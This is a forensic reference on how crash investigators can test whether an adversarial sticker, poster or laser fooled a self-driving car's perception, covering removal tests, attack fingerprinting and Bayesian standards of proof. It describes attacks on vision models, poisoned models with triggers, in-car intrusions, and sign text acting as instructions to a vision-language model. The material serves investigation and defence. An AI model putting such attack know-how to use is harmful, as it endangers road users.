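Investigators need three versions of the sign: the original with its sticker, a clean sign of the same type, and one with a harmless pattern of the same size and colours in the same place, for instance with the colours rearranged at random. Any sticker covers part of the sign, so a comparison with the clean sign alone can't show whether the particular pattern mattered. Several harmless patterns are better than one, since a single pattern might disturb the detector by accident.

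The team decides what counts as a miss before the first run, so that it cannot later pick the definition that best fits its suspicion. From 50 km/h, a car braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared needs about 32 metres to stop. The team could therefore count a miss whenever the software has not registered the sign by 32 metres before the stop line.

Investigators should switch between the three versions in random order, so that a change in the light doesn't affect only one of them. The person who counts the misses in the logs shouldn't know which sign was up. The car has to stay offline so that its software can't update halfway through. If the car uses spatial memorization, the driver should drive past the sign after every run to clear the stored sign.

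A single run with each sign is weak evidence that the sticker caused the miss. Suppose the sticker has no effect and the car misses this sign in 20% of approaches because of the sun. The chance that it misses the sign with the sticker and then detects the clean one is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. If the team runs five such pairs, the chance of getting that result in all five is $0.16^5$, or about 1 in 10,000.

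With 20 runs for each version, the counts might come out in several ways:

| Misses with original pattern | Misses with harmless patterns | Misses with clean sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | The particular pattern causes most of the misses |
| 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Any sticker of this size and colour has much the same effect |
| 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | The car usually misses this sign in low sun |
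| 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | The pattern has little or no effect on this car in these conditions |

Even 20 runs leave much uncertainty. With 16 misses out of 20, the usual 95% range for the true rate runs from about 56% to 94%. With 2 out of 20, it runs from about 1% to 32%. The ranges don't overlap, so the first result in the table would be strong evidence that the sticker affected the car. How much that would add to the whole case depends on the other evidence.

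The ranges assume the runs are independent. In the tests on production cars, each pattern either always fooled a car or never did, so investigators may learn little more from 20 nearly identical runs than from three. Slightly varying the car's position within the lane makes the runs more informative, as long as the positions are plausible for the crash.

The team then repeats the runs, changing one condition at a time, for example by driving under cloud, at dusk or at a different speed. It can also park the car at set distances from the sign, such as every five metres, and record several images at each. If the sticker only works under cloud, it is a poor explanation for a crash in low sun.

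Light is the hardest condition to repeat. If each run takes five minutes, including the time to change the sign, 60 runs take five hours. The sun moves too far in that time, so the team might test only during the half hour around the time of the crash. That allows six runs a day, so the full test takes ten days of similar weather. The sun's path can also shift by up to 4 degrees over ten days, so the test should start soon after the crash.

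Other means of attack have to be removed differently. If the crashed car's windscreen is scratched in front of the camera, a mechanic can fit it to the test car and then swap it for an undamaged one. If the words on a sign may have acted as instructions to a vision-language model, investigators can compare them with neutral text in the same colours. If they suspect a laser or projector that is no longer there, they may have to edit the stripe or false shape out of the recorded images. For an appearing attack, they compare the scene with and without the suspicious object and count false detections.

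### From the missed sign to the crash

The removal test shows whether the sticker makes the car miss the sign. Whether the miss led to the crash depends on when the car could still have stopped. At 50 km/h, a car braking hard at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop. If the drives show that the sticker hides the sign all the way to the stop line, the car had no chance to stop for it.

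Suppose instead that the sticker works from far away but the car always detects the sign at 20 metres. The car would then have to brake at nearly 5 metres per second squared to stop at the line, even if it started braking immediately. Its software may or may not brake that hard for a sign it detects late. Investigators can test this in a simulator by withholding the sign from the software until the car is 20 metres away. The simulator can't reproduce the sticker, but this test only requires it to reproduce the car's movement.

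Investigators should also run the simulation with the sign detected correctly from the start. If the car still crashes, the sticker wasn't necessary for the crash, and they need to look for a fault in planning or control. In a car with driver assistance, a replay can show when the system would have braked or warned the driver, but not what a distracted driver would have done after a warning.

### Innocent triggering entities

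A triggering entity may have nothing to do with an attack, as the red truck shows. In another case that Feng and colleagues analysed, LAV stopped for a traffic light that was working properly but wasn't meant for its road, and switching the light to green prevented the stop.

In several other cases, the triggering entity was the vehicle that the car hit. This is expected, since moving a vehicle out of the way prevents a collision with it in almost any crash. Suppose a car drives into a parked van because a poster beside the road made its software miss the van. Removing either the van or the poster prevents the crash, but only removing the poster makes the software detect the van. Investigators who suspect a perturbation should therefore look for the change in perception that the perturbation is supposed to cause, rather than stop at the first change that prevents the crash.

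Even then, the poster could be an ordinary advertisement that happens to confuse this detector. A removal test gives the same result whether or not somebody designed the pattern to fool a car, so investigators have to examine the pattern itself.

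## Telling a deliberate pattern from an ordinary failure

A removal test may show that a car misses a stop sign because of a sticker on it, but the sticker could still be a football club's badge that happens to confuse the detector. Before calling it an attack, investigators need to rule out ordinary explanations and look for signs that somebody designed the pattern to fool a model.

| Rival explanation | Observation that supports it | Observation that points to an attack instead |
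|---|---|---|
| Glare or darkness | The car also misses a clean sign in the same light | The car detects a clean sign in the same light, or the glare comes from a direction where there was no sun or lamp |
| Dirt or a cracked windscreen | Errors occur in one part of the picture, on other roads too | Errors occur only near one object, even with a clean, undamaged windscreen |
| A worn sign | The car misses equally worn signs elsewhere | The car detects an equally worn sign without the pattern |
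| An innocent look-alike | People and unrelated detectors also see a sign in the object | People see nothing like a sign, but the car's detector reports one |
| A software fault | The same failure happens where there is no unusual object | The failure stops when only the pattern changes |
| A tampered model | The software in the car differs from the manufacturer's release | An untouched copy of the release makes the same error |

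Two causes can also act together. Suppose a detector normally gives a sign a score of 0.8 and reports it only if the score is at least 0.5. If low sun lowers the score by 0.2 and a sticker lowers it by another 0.2, the car misses the sign only when both are present. Investigators who found that the car copes with low sun alone would be wrong to dismiss the sun as a cause.

### Light, weather and worn signs

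Investigators can test the effects of glare and darkness fairly easily by putting up a clean sign and repeating the approach in the same light. Fog and heavy rain are harder to repeat. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) offers a partial substitute for recreating them. Its method adds artificial bad weather to images in increasing strengths and records the lowest strength at which a detector fails. The average over many images measures how much bad weather the detector can tolerate. The paper applies seven kinds of image change to four detectors, including versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN.

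Investigators could do the same with the crashed car's software and clear-weather images of the approach. If the software still detects the sign in artificial fog much thicker than the fog on the day of the crash, the fog alone is a poor explanation for the failure. Artificial fog only approximates real fog, so a narrow margin would be weak evidence.

Sunlight usually fades a sign fairly evenly, whereas a sticker changes only part of it. The road authority may have records of other signs of the same type and age. Driving the car past them a few times would show whether it has trouble with faded signs in general.

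### Cracked glass

A stone that hits the windscreen can leave an accidental pattern in front of the camera. Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari (2026), in *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras*, report two real-world experiments in which broken glass made detectors fail. They also simulated how cracks spread through glass, added these cracks to collections of driving images and ran three types of detector on the results.

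An earlier version of the study, *Generating camera failures as a class of physics-based adversarial examples* (2024), reports results for the YOLOv8 detector on KITTI, a public set of street scenes. The team shifted and mirrored 65 photographs of real broken glass from a stock image website to make 10,000 crack patterns. They scored the detector only on objects behind the cracks, using average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false detections.

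| Object | Original images | With photographs of real cracks | With simulated cracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 58.99% | 50.70% | 57.73% |
| Truck | 12.39% | 3.59% | 3.76% |
| Pedestrian | 25.64% | 69.72% | 17.84% |

The photographed cracks lowered the score for cars and trucks but nearly tripled it for pedestrians, which Prabhakar and colleagues call counter-intuitive. Each crack covers different objects, so the columns may not compare the same pedestrians. The truck figures may also rest on very few trucks, since the truck score for a third set of cracks, generated by a neural network, was exactly 33.33% at all three levels of strictness. The figures suggest that cracks can make a detector miss things, but they are too erratic to show how often. The 2026 version uses more realistic cracks, so its results may differ.

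Prabhakar and colleagues report that the simulated cracks did not significantly shift the overall statistics of the images. A car that monitors its camera for unusual images might therefore not detect a crack.

A crack in the glass stays in the same place in the picture, while a sign moves across the picture as the car approaches. The crack therefore interferes with the sign in only some frames, whereas a sticker on the sign moves with it. Investigators can mark where in the picture each missed detection occurred and compare those positions with the crack's. They should also check video from before the impact, because the crash itself may have cracked the glass.

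Prabhakar and colleagues call their cracked-glass images adversarial samples, although a real crack is usually not caused by an attacker. An investigator who uses the term should explain it, or readers may assume that the investigator is alleging an attack.

### The stop sign on the billboard

A Tesla on Autopilot braked sharply for a stop sign pictured in a billboard advertisement. Its detector had arguably labelled the picture correctly, but the system mistakenly treated the pictured sign as one that applied to the car. Most other detectors would probably have reported a stop sign too, as would most people asked what the billboard showed.

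People would usually see an adversarial poster as an ordinary one, and perhaps only some detectors would report a sign. Investigators can test what people see by showing photographs taken from the car's position to people who know nothing about the case and asking which traffic signs they see.

Investigators can also check the object's history. An advertiser can say who designed a billboard, when it went up and where else it appeared. If the same advertisement hung in fifty places and the car brakes at all of them, an attack at this one place is much less likely.

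But someone could also put up a picture of a stop sign to make cars brake, after reading that they brake for such pictures. Examining the picture would not reveal that intent. Messages, purchases or a video of the person waiting for a car to brake would be better evidence.

### Faults and intruders in the software

An ordinary software fault should also show up elsewhere, so investigators can ask the manufacturer whether other cars with the same version have missed similar objects. They can also check whether the detector or a later stage made the error. In Tempe, for example, the software's design explained why the labels kept changing.

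To check for tampering, investigators can compare a hash of the model in the car with one from the manufacturer's release. A match shows that nobody has changed the model since its release, but it does not rule out poisoning during training, because the released model would already contain the flaw. A poisoned model might respond to a trigger pattern that has little effect on any other model.

An intruder in the car's computer could also alter the camera images or the steering commands. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) looked for changes in behaviour that would distinguish such attacks. They used a small robot car that followed a track by camera at 1 to 2 metres per second. They tested each type of attack in ten runs, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack.

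| Attack | Average steering deviation | Processing time per image | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| False lane lines from a projector | 0.274 | −6.5% | +4.0% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.272 | +23.8% | −21.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.419 | +3,360% | −68.5% |
| Altered steering commands | 0.723 | +2.1% | −0.3% |
| Dropped camera images | 0.083 | +25.3% | −74.8% |

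The perturbations slowed the computer because Nguyen and colleagues calculated them on the car itself while it was driving. Someone who puts up a printed pattern has already calculated it on another computer, so the car would process its images at the usual speed. The projector attack, the only one in the table that reached the car through its camera, caused wrong steering with normal processing, and a printed pattern would probably do the same. A sudden slowdown would instead suggest an intruder or a fault.

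Normal processing times don't rule out an intruder, since altering the steering commands took almost no computing time. That attack also had the largest average effect on steering, but the effect varied so much between runs that the average is uncertain. Investigators would have to compare the model's output with the commands that reached the wheels to detect it.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't report how often someone could identify an attack from a single run, and they didn't test glare, dirt or other ordinary failures. A car that steers wrongly because of glare would presumably also process its images at normal speed. The signatures may therefore help distinguish a roadside pattern from some intrusions, but probably not from glare.

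In *Towards an AI-Based After-Collision Forensic Analysis Protocol for Autonomous Vehicles*, Sharma, Siddanagaiah and Kul (2020) proposed a protocol for investigating whether an attack targeted a vehicle's sensors. Its three phases are data curation, analysis and decision making. Sharma and colleagues argue that a YOLO detector tested with SORT, a method for tracking objects from one image to the next, could extract traffic information for the investigation.

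Investigators could run such a detector on the car's video and compare the results with the car's own log. If the detector finds a van for three seconds and the log contains no van, they know which part of the video to examine. Someone should also watch the video, because a mismatch may only mean that the car's detector is worse at recognising vans, and a pattern may fool both detectors and leave no mismatch.

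### Comparing the pattern with harmless ones

If someone computed the pattern to fool a detector, it should disturb at least some detectors more than an ordinary pattern of the same size would. Investigators can test this without the car, using freely available detectors, including those that published attacks have used as surrogates. Unlike the removal test, this test checks whether the pattern looks like the product of an attack method.

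Suppose investigators prepare 99 harmless stickers that match the suspicious one in size and are similar in colour. They photograph each of the 100 stickers separately on the same sign from the same positions, then rank them by how much each lowers a detector's score for the sign. If the suspicious sticker were just another harmless one, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first.

The choice of harmless stickers matters. Shapes alone can disturb a detector, and rearranging a sticker's colours at random destroys its shapes. If the sticker being tested shows a face, many of the 99 harmless ones should too. Otherwise, the test may only show that faces disturb the detector more than coloured dots do.

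Investigators should also choose the detectors in advance. Suppose they try 20 and count any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time. If the results are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The best evidence of a deliberate pattern would be a strong effect on one public detector and a much weaker effect on the others, because a computed pattern usually works best on the model used to compute it. An accidental look-alike would more likely cause errors in several models.

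A sticker may still be a deliberate attack even if it has little effect on every detector investigators test. The attacker may have used a surrogate that investigators haven't tried, and the choice of surrogate made a large difference in the tests on production cars. An attacker who tried out pieces of tape directly on the target car wouldn't have needed a surrogate, and the resulting pattern might have little effect on any other detector.

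### Recovering a perturbation from an image

A pattern may also carry statistical traces of the method that produced it, known as an attack fingerprint. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a programme called Reverse Engineering of Deceptions to study these traces. According to DARPA's *RED*, the programme aims to automatically identify the tools behind an attack and build databases of them, because the tools may help to identify the attacker. The programme also covers fake media, such as falsified videos.

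Most of this research starts with an image file that someone has altered slightly. To study the alteration, researchers first try to separate it from the picture. If the original image is $x$ and the perturbation is $\delta$, the altered image is $x' = x + \delta$. The examiner has only $x'$, so the examiner estimates the original, $\hat{x}$, and subtracts it:

$$\hat{\delta} = x' - \hat{x}$$

The simplest way to estimate the perturbation is to compress the attacked image as a JPEG, which discards fine detail and much of the perturbation with it, and subtract the result from the attacked image. If an attack raises a pixel's brightness from 120 to 124 and compression lowers it to 121, the estimated perturbation is 3 instead of the true 4. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) used this method in their DARPA-funded paper, *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*.

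Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, trained a neural network to estimate the original image from an altered one. The training pairs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which they altered with three attack methods. At first they trained the network only to produce an image close to the original. The pixels were fairly accurate, but the classifier gave only 42.8% of the cleaned images the same label as the original. A small error left in certain pixels can be enough to keep the attack working.

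Gong and colleagues therefore added two further goals to the training. The classifier should give the cleaned image the same label as the original, and it should make the attacker's intended mistake, or whatever mistake the real attack caused, when the recovered perturbation is added to the original. In simplified form, the training minimises

$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_1 + \lambda \Big[ \mathrm{CE}\big(f(\hat{x}), f(x)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x + \hat{\delta}), f(x')\big) \Big]$$

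where $f$ is the classifier, CE measures how far apart two of its outputs are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the two added goals. During training, the team also cropped the images and mixed parts of them together so that the network would learn to handle new images.

With these changes, 85.71% of the cleaned images received the original label. The recovered perturbations reproduced the attack's wrong label in 80.43% of cases. For two attack methods not used in training, the rate was 88.39% for AutoAttack but only 63.48% for Feature Attack.

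The method did much worse against an attacker who knew the cleaning network and designed the perturbation to withstand it. Only 36.29% of the cleaned images then received the original label, and 57.11% of the recovered perturbations reproduced the wrong label. An attacker who expects a forensic examination could make recovery considerably harder.

### Identifying the attack method

Once researchers have estimated the perturbation, they can train a second network to recognise which method produced it. Nicholson and Emanuele altered images from Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, in 17 ways, using four attack methods at four strengths each and a digital patch. A network that received the true perturbation identified the method and strength in 99.4% of cases, compared with about 6% for random guessing. Accuracy was 85.05% with the JPEG estimate and 54.84% with the altered image alone.

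The fingerprints were less distinct when the attacks were closer in strength. After Nicholson and Emanuele added four weaker versions of one attack, accuracy with the JPEG estimate fell to 72.11%.

Goebel and colleagues looked for traces of an attack without estimating the original image. One of their methods counts how often each pair of brightness values occurs in neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, and a perturbation makes them differ more often. A network then learns to recognise the counts that different attacks produce.

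In *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021), Dotter, Xie and colleagues tried to distinguish three attack methods on small pictures. On colour pictures, their classifier recognised the fast gradient sign method more reliably than DeepFool or the Carlini and Wagner attack, but in one set of tests on handwritten digits, that method was the hardest to recognise. In several tests, the classifier couldn't determine an attack's settings at all.

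| Study | Images | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholson and Emanuele | Imagenette | Identify one of 17 combinations of method and strength | 85.05% accuracy with the JPEG estimate |
| Goebel and colleagues | ImageNet | Detect whether an image has a perturbation | Score of 0.970, where 1 is perfect |
| Goebel and colleagues | ImageNet | Identify the target network, method and settings (13 classes, one of them untouched images) | Best score of 0.928 |
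| Dotter and colleagues | CIFAR-10, small colour pictures | Identify one of three methods | 50% to 78% accuracy |
| Dotter and colleagues | MNIST, handwritten digits | Identify one of three methods | 66% to 100% accuracy |

Correctly identifying the attack method does not show who used it. Dotter and colleagues generated their attacks with a software library that anyone can download. A fingerprint might still support other evidence, for instance if police find the same software and surrogate model on a suspect's computer.

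### From image files to a weathered sticker

The accuracies in the table all come from image files, not printed patterns. Many of the perturbations changed each pixel by only a few brightness steps. Printing, sunlight, a dirty lens and video compression could easily remove such changes or add larger ones. Gong and colleagues avoided blurring and recolouring their training images because either would interfere with recovering the perturbation, but a roadside pattern is blurred and recoloured before it is recorded.

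The JPEG method relies on compression removing a perturbation that is still present in the file, which is a problem for crash video. If the car has already compressed its video, much of the perturbation may be gone, and the subtraction may mainly recover traces of the video compression. Those traces could look like a fingerprint but be unrelated to any attack.

In other ways, a roadside pattern is easier to examine. It has to be large and strong enough for a camera to pick up, so investigators can often photograph it directly. They also know what a standard stop sign looks like, so they can separate the pattern from the original fairly easily. But there is no established collection of printed and weathered patterns from known attack methods to compare the pattern with.

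Investigators could build one by printing patterns from several published methods, leaving them outdoors for different periods and recording them with the type of camera in the crashed car. They would also need ordinary advertisements, graffiti and damaged signs. Nicholson and Emanuele's classifier has no category for an innocent or unknown pattern, so it would assign a football badge to one of its 17 attack classes. A classifier for crash work must be able to return "none of these", and someone should test it on methods and printers it was not trained on.

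The original artwork on a suspect's computer would be better for a fingerprint examination because it has not gone through a printer or camera. The published accuracies might still not apply. Most are for faint changes spread across a whole image, whereas a sticker's artwork may contain bold shapes that an attacker optimised for many distances and lighting conditions.

### Saliency maps and patch detectors

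A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. Gong and colleagues use such maps to compare what a classifier relied on before and after an attack. In one example, an attack makes the classifier label a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, as a shower curtain. Comparing the maps for the two labels can help an examiner find the parts of the image that the attack exploited.

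In a crash investigation, a map might highlight a roadside poster when the car reported a false stop sign. That would be a good reason to cover the poster and repeat the test, but it wouldn't show that anyone designed the poster to have this effect, because the map could highlight the billboard with the pictured stop sign just as strongly.

Saliency maps are harder to use when an attack hides an object, because there may be no detection to explain. The investigator has to choose which of the detector's many low scores to examine, and a different choice can produce a different map. Many maps are also coarse, so a highlighted area may contain both a distant sign and the sticker on it.

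A patch detector searches an image for areas that resemble adversarial patches. Investigators can use one to search hours of video quickly, but it can miss a patch, as detectors usually did with L-HAWK's patch when the laser was off. It can also flag harmless things, and might well do so with a colourful advertisement or graffiti. If attacks are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false leads than real ones.

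An alarm also doesn't show how the crashed car responded to the object. Investigators should treat the flagged area as a candidate for a removal test and record how many other objects along the route the program flagged. The alarm for the sticker is much weaker evidence if the program also flagged three shop signs and a bus.

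## How much evidence a finding of attack needs

If attacks are very rare, even an accurate test will mostly raise false alarms. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, shows how far a test result should change the estimated chance that an attack caused a car's perception failure. It is easiest to use with odds. A chance of 1 in 10,000, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 9,999. The rule is

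$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid N)}$$

where $A$ means that an attack caused the failure, $N$ means that something else did, and $E$ is the evidence. $P(A)/P(N)$ is the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone considers the evidence. Statisticians call the last fraction the likelihood ratio. It gives how many times likelier the evidence is with an attack than without one.

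### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose attacks cause 1 in 10,000 of the perception failures that lead to crashes, so the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. A patch detector raises an alarm in 95% of attacks and in 1% of other cases. Its likelihood ratio is 95, so an alarm raises the odds to 95 to 9,999. The probability that an attack caused the failure is then 95 / (95 + 9,999), or about 0.9%.

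If 100 out of a million crashes involved attacks, the other 999,900 would not. A detector that raised an alarm in 95 of the attacks and 9,999 of the other crashes would be right about an attack in fewer than 1 in 100 alarms.

Investigators then run a removal test, and the car misses the sign far more often with the suspicious sticker than without it. Suppose 80% of attacks and 0.4% of other cases give this result, so it is 200 times as likely in an attack. The odds of an attack rise to 19,000 to 9,999, a probability of about 66%. Of the million crashes, 76 attacks and about 40 other cases would produce both results.

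The outcome depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior chance of an attack (invented) | After the alarm | After the alarm and the removal test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1.9% |

More runs of the removal test would not help much. Suppose the car misses the sign in 16 of 20 runs with the sticker, and normally in 15% of runs with harmless stickers. If the runs are independent, 16 misses are more than a billion times more likely at a true miss rate of 80% than at 15%, which is overwhelming evidence that the sticker fools the car. But a football badge that happens to fool the car would give the same result. If innocent objects do this in 0.4% of cases without an attack, the likelihood ratio for an attack can't exceed 250, however many runs the team makes.

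Evidence about who made the sticker can overcome this limit. Suppose a camera recorded someone at the junction, and police find the sticker's artwork on that person's computer. If such a find is 1,000 times more likely when there was an attack than when there wasn't (this figure is also invented), the odds rise to about 1,900 to 1 in favor of an attack.

### When the two tests are not independent

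Multiplying by 95 and then by 200 assumes that the tests are independent, both among attacks and among other cases. That is doubtful, because a bold, high-contrast sticker might well set off a patch detector and also confuse sign recognition, even if nobody designed it to. The second likelihood ratio should therefore cover only cases in which the detector has already raised an alarm:

$$\frac{P(E_2 \mid A, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid N, E_1)}$$

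Here $E_1$ is the alarm and $E_2$ is the result of the removal test. Suppose the removal test is positive in 4% of the innocent cases with an alarm, instead of 0.4%. The ratio falls from 200 to 20, and the final probability falls from 66% to 16%. If the second test were another patch detector that reacts to the same features as the first, its ratio would be close to 1 and the probability would stay near 0.9%.

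Investigators could in principle measure this overlap by running both tests on objects they know are not attacks. But a removal test can take days, and at a rate of 0.4% they would need about a thousand objects to find four that fool the car, so the ratio will usually be a rough estimate.

An alarm is also weaker evidence when more objects are in view. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of objects rather than 1% of crashes, and the video shows 30 benign objects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. The likelihood ratio of an alarm then drops from 95 to less than 4.

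### Where a prior could come from

No count of attacks on driving perception exists, so investigators must use indirect evidence to estimate the prior probability that an attack caused a crash. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, sort threats into four levels. The lowest is a weakness demonstrated on a task unrelated to vehicles, and the highest is a reported weakness affecting a vehicle on the road. They place a few real incidents at or near the top level, but note that people generally assume such incidents are not malicious. The assumption is reasonable, but it can become circular if investigators don't look for attacks because none are on record.

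Investigators found no attacks in the 17 crashes covered by the Tempe, BlueCruise, FSD and comma.ai investigations, but so few crashes set only a very loose upper limit on the share caused by attacks. Even if investigators would have recognized every attack, the result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with attacks causing up to 16% of such crashes. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 properly examined crashes without a single attack.

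Another way to estimate the prior is to multiply separate estimates. Suppose people put up 200 patterns a year, 7% of them work on passing cars, and 1% of those that work cause a crash. The patterns would then cause 0.14 crashes a year. If ordinary perception failures cause 1,400 crashes a year, the prior is about 1 in 10,000. Only the 7% is based on data. It is roughly the success rate in the tests on production cars. If people put up 2,000 patterns instead of 200, the prior is 1 in 1,000.

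Even familiar crimes can be undercounted. *Fire and Arson Scene Investigation*, a US guide for public safety personnel, reports that arson accounted for almost 16% of reported fires in 1997. According to the guide, this figure is probably too low because investigators treat a fire as accidental until they can prove otherwise. The arson figure can't tell us how common attacks on cars are, since they take far more skill than setting a fire, but a similar presumption could cause crash statistics to omit attacks.

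Bayes' rule also shows why a crash report that mentions no attack is weak evidence against one if nobody looked. Suppose investigators would recognize and record only 5% of attacks. A report that mentions no attack is then 95% likely if there was one and almost certain if there was not, so it lowers the odds of an attack by only about 5%. If investigators would recognize and record 90% of attacks, the same report would lower the odds by about 90%.

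Facts about a crash, such as a threat against the car's owner or an earlier crash at the same sign, can raise the prior probability of an attack. Investigators who include such a fact in the prior must not count it again as evidence.

### Ruling out everything else

An investigator who blames an attack only because glare, dirt and software faults have been ruled out is using reasoning that fire investigators call "negative corpus". Smith (2012), in *The Death of Negative Corpus*, describes it as the belief that eliminating the known causes proves another cause for which there is no evidence. The US National Fire Protection Association rejected the method in the 2011 edition of NFPA 921, its guide to fire investigation.

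In *State of New Jersey v. Ronal Ordonez-Lima*, the judge (Ostrer, 2024) applied the guide to a house fire that killed two people. Video showed the defendant alone on the porch shortly before the flames appeared. A detective ruled out accidental causes and concluded that someone had held a flame to "available combustibles", but he couldn't say what these were. He had also dismissed an electrical fault without having the wires beside the door examined in a laboratory. The judge barred him from presenting either conclusion to the jury. The ruling was about the detective's method and did not decide whether the defendant was guilty.

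Ruling out some causes of a crash makes the remaining ones more likely, but perhaps not likely enough to support a finding of attack. Suppose the prior odds of an attack are again 1 to 9,999, and investigators rule out ordinary causes that account for 99% of the probability that there was no attack. The odds of an attack are then about 1 to 100, a probability of roughly 1%. Investigators therefore also need positive evidence, such as a pattern that passes a removal test.

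A finding of attack doesn't always need physical evidence from the roadside. According to Ostrer, the fire investigation guide NFPA 921 lets investigators infer how a fire started without finding the ignition source, but only in limited circumstances and if the inference fits all the known facts. Similarly, a coloured stripe in the car's original video could support a finding of a laser attack after the laser is gone. If two or more explanations remain, the guide requires investigators to call the cause undetermined.

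### Three standards of proof

The same evidence can be enough for a safety board but not for a criminal court. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau compared standards of proof in a 2008 research report. It described the civil standard, the balance of probabilities, as a likelihood above 50%. For its own findings, it uses "probable", which it defines as more than 66%. It also cited US research in which people generally put proof beyond reasonable doubt at 90% or more.

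| Standard | Approximate probability | Combined likelihood ratio needed from prior odds of 1 to 9,999 |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities (civil courts) | More than 50% | About 10,000 |
| "Probable" (ATSB) | More than 66% | About 19,400 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt (criminal courts) | 90% or more | At least 90,000 |

The two tests in the invented example have a combined ratio of 19,000. That would meet the civil standard, fall just short of the ATSB's, and be far too weak for a conviction.

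Real cases don't allow such fine distinctions. A Queensland coroner called it misconceived to suggest that anyone could measure the accuracy of such judgements so precisely. The ATSB replied that it intended the 66% only as a guide to what "probable" means. Courts have also been reluctant to express their standards of proof as percentages.

The NTSB requires no fixed percentage of certainty for a finding of probable cause. ATSB quotes a review by the research organization RAND, which found that the board demanded more certainty in prominent cases, sometimes as much as a criminal court. The first crash attributed to an adversarial pattern would be a prominent case. The board's term is easy to misread because "probable cause" in US criminal law is the much lower standard that police need for an arrest.

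The ATSB warns that calling something "the most likely explanation" only compares it with the other explanations. If the probability is 40% for an attack, 35% for glare and 25% for a software fault, an attack is the most likely explanation, even though there probably wasn't one.

Investigators must also decide whether a percentage applies to one link in the chain of events or to the whole chain. ATSB applies its standard to each link separately, and points out that two links at 67% give a combined likelihood of only about 45%. The 66% in the invented example covers only the claim that an attack caused the perception failure. If there were a 90% chance that the failure contributed to the crash, the probability that an attack contributed to it would be 59%.

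### Several causes at once

The ATSB counts an event or condition that increases risk as a contributing factor if the accident would probably not have happened without it. Suppose a sticker hides a stop sign from a car under Level 2 control, the driver is looking at a phone, and the car has no stored map that includes the sign. If changing any one of these would have prevented the crash, all three are contributing factors. The ATSB does not rank contributing factors, partly because people may read a ranking as a division of blame.

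Evidence of low sun should lower the odds that the sticker was an attack, because the sun could instead explain why the software missed the sign. Finding the phone should not lower them, because it doesn't explain the software's error.

The ATSB's test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the crash. If the sticker and the low sun can each hide the sign alone, the crash still happens when only one is removed, so the test wrongly rules out both. Investigators therefore have to test each cause without the other.

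The test can also include too much if investigators apply it too literally. ATSB gives the example of a train that leaves ten minutes late because its driver was late for work, and later collides with a bus at a level crossing. The collision would not have happened if the train had left on time, but leaving late did not make the journey more dangerous. A poster would be just as irrelevant if its only effect was that a driver slowed down to look at it and reached a junction a second later.

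### Cause without intent

An artist, an advertiser, a prankster or someone trying to cause a crash could put up the same picture, and the manufacturer would have the same reason to fix the software in each case.

Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, separate the question of whether an AI system caused an incident from the question of why. They study systems deliberately made malicious, not adversarial patterns, but the separation is just as useful here. Fire investigators who did not separate cause from intent classified fires as "undetermined" because they did not know what the homeowner had intended, which made US fire statistics less accurate (NFPA Journal, 2020). If crash investigators did the same, a pattern shown to have fooled a car might never enter the statistics that future priors depend on.

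The ATSB leaves suspected sabotage mainly to a parallel investigation by the police or another agency. It mentions suspected sabotage only where readers need that information to understand the accident. A safety board could therefore report that a pattern caused the failure without deciding who put it there or why.

### A scale of findings

The five-step scale below is this reference's own proposal. Its threshold for "probable" comes from ATSB. Its test for "established" comes from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' *Factsheet for NFPA 921*, which says that investigators have determined a fire's cause if exactly one hypothesis survives testing against all the data.

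| Finding | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | The suspected pattern or light did not cause the failure | Data showing that the car detected the object in time, or a removal test with enough runs to rule out all but a very small effect |
| Not supported | Investigators looked and found nothing that points to an attack | An examination of the scene, the camera and the original video |
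| Possible | An attack fits the facts, but another explanation does too | A suspicious object or light in view, and a failure that it could explain |
| Probable | An attack is more than 66% likely | A removal test on the same model and software, evidence that someone designed the pattern to fool a model, and tests of the main rival explanations |
| Established | Only an attack fits all the data | The evidence for "probable", a repeat of the key tests by an independent team, and evidence of who made or placed the pattern and what they knew |

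If an attack used only light, then instead of the removal test, investigators would need original images that show the light and tests with the light edited out. They would also need evidence of the equipment or the person who used it, instead of evidence of the pattern's design.

Investigators should rate separately whether the pattern caused the perception failure, whether the failure contributed to the crash, and whether someone intended to fool a car. For example, they might establish that a mural hid a pedestrian from the software, conclude that this probably contributed to the crash, and find no evidence that anyone intended it to fool a car.

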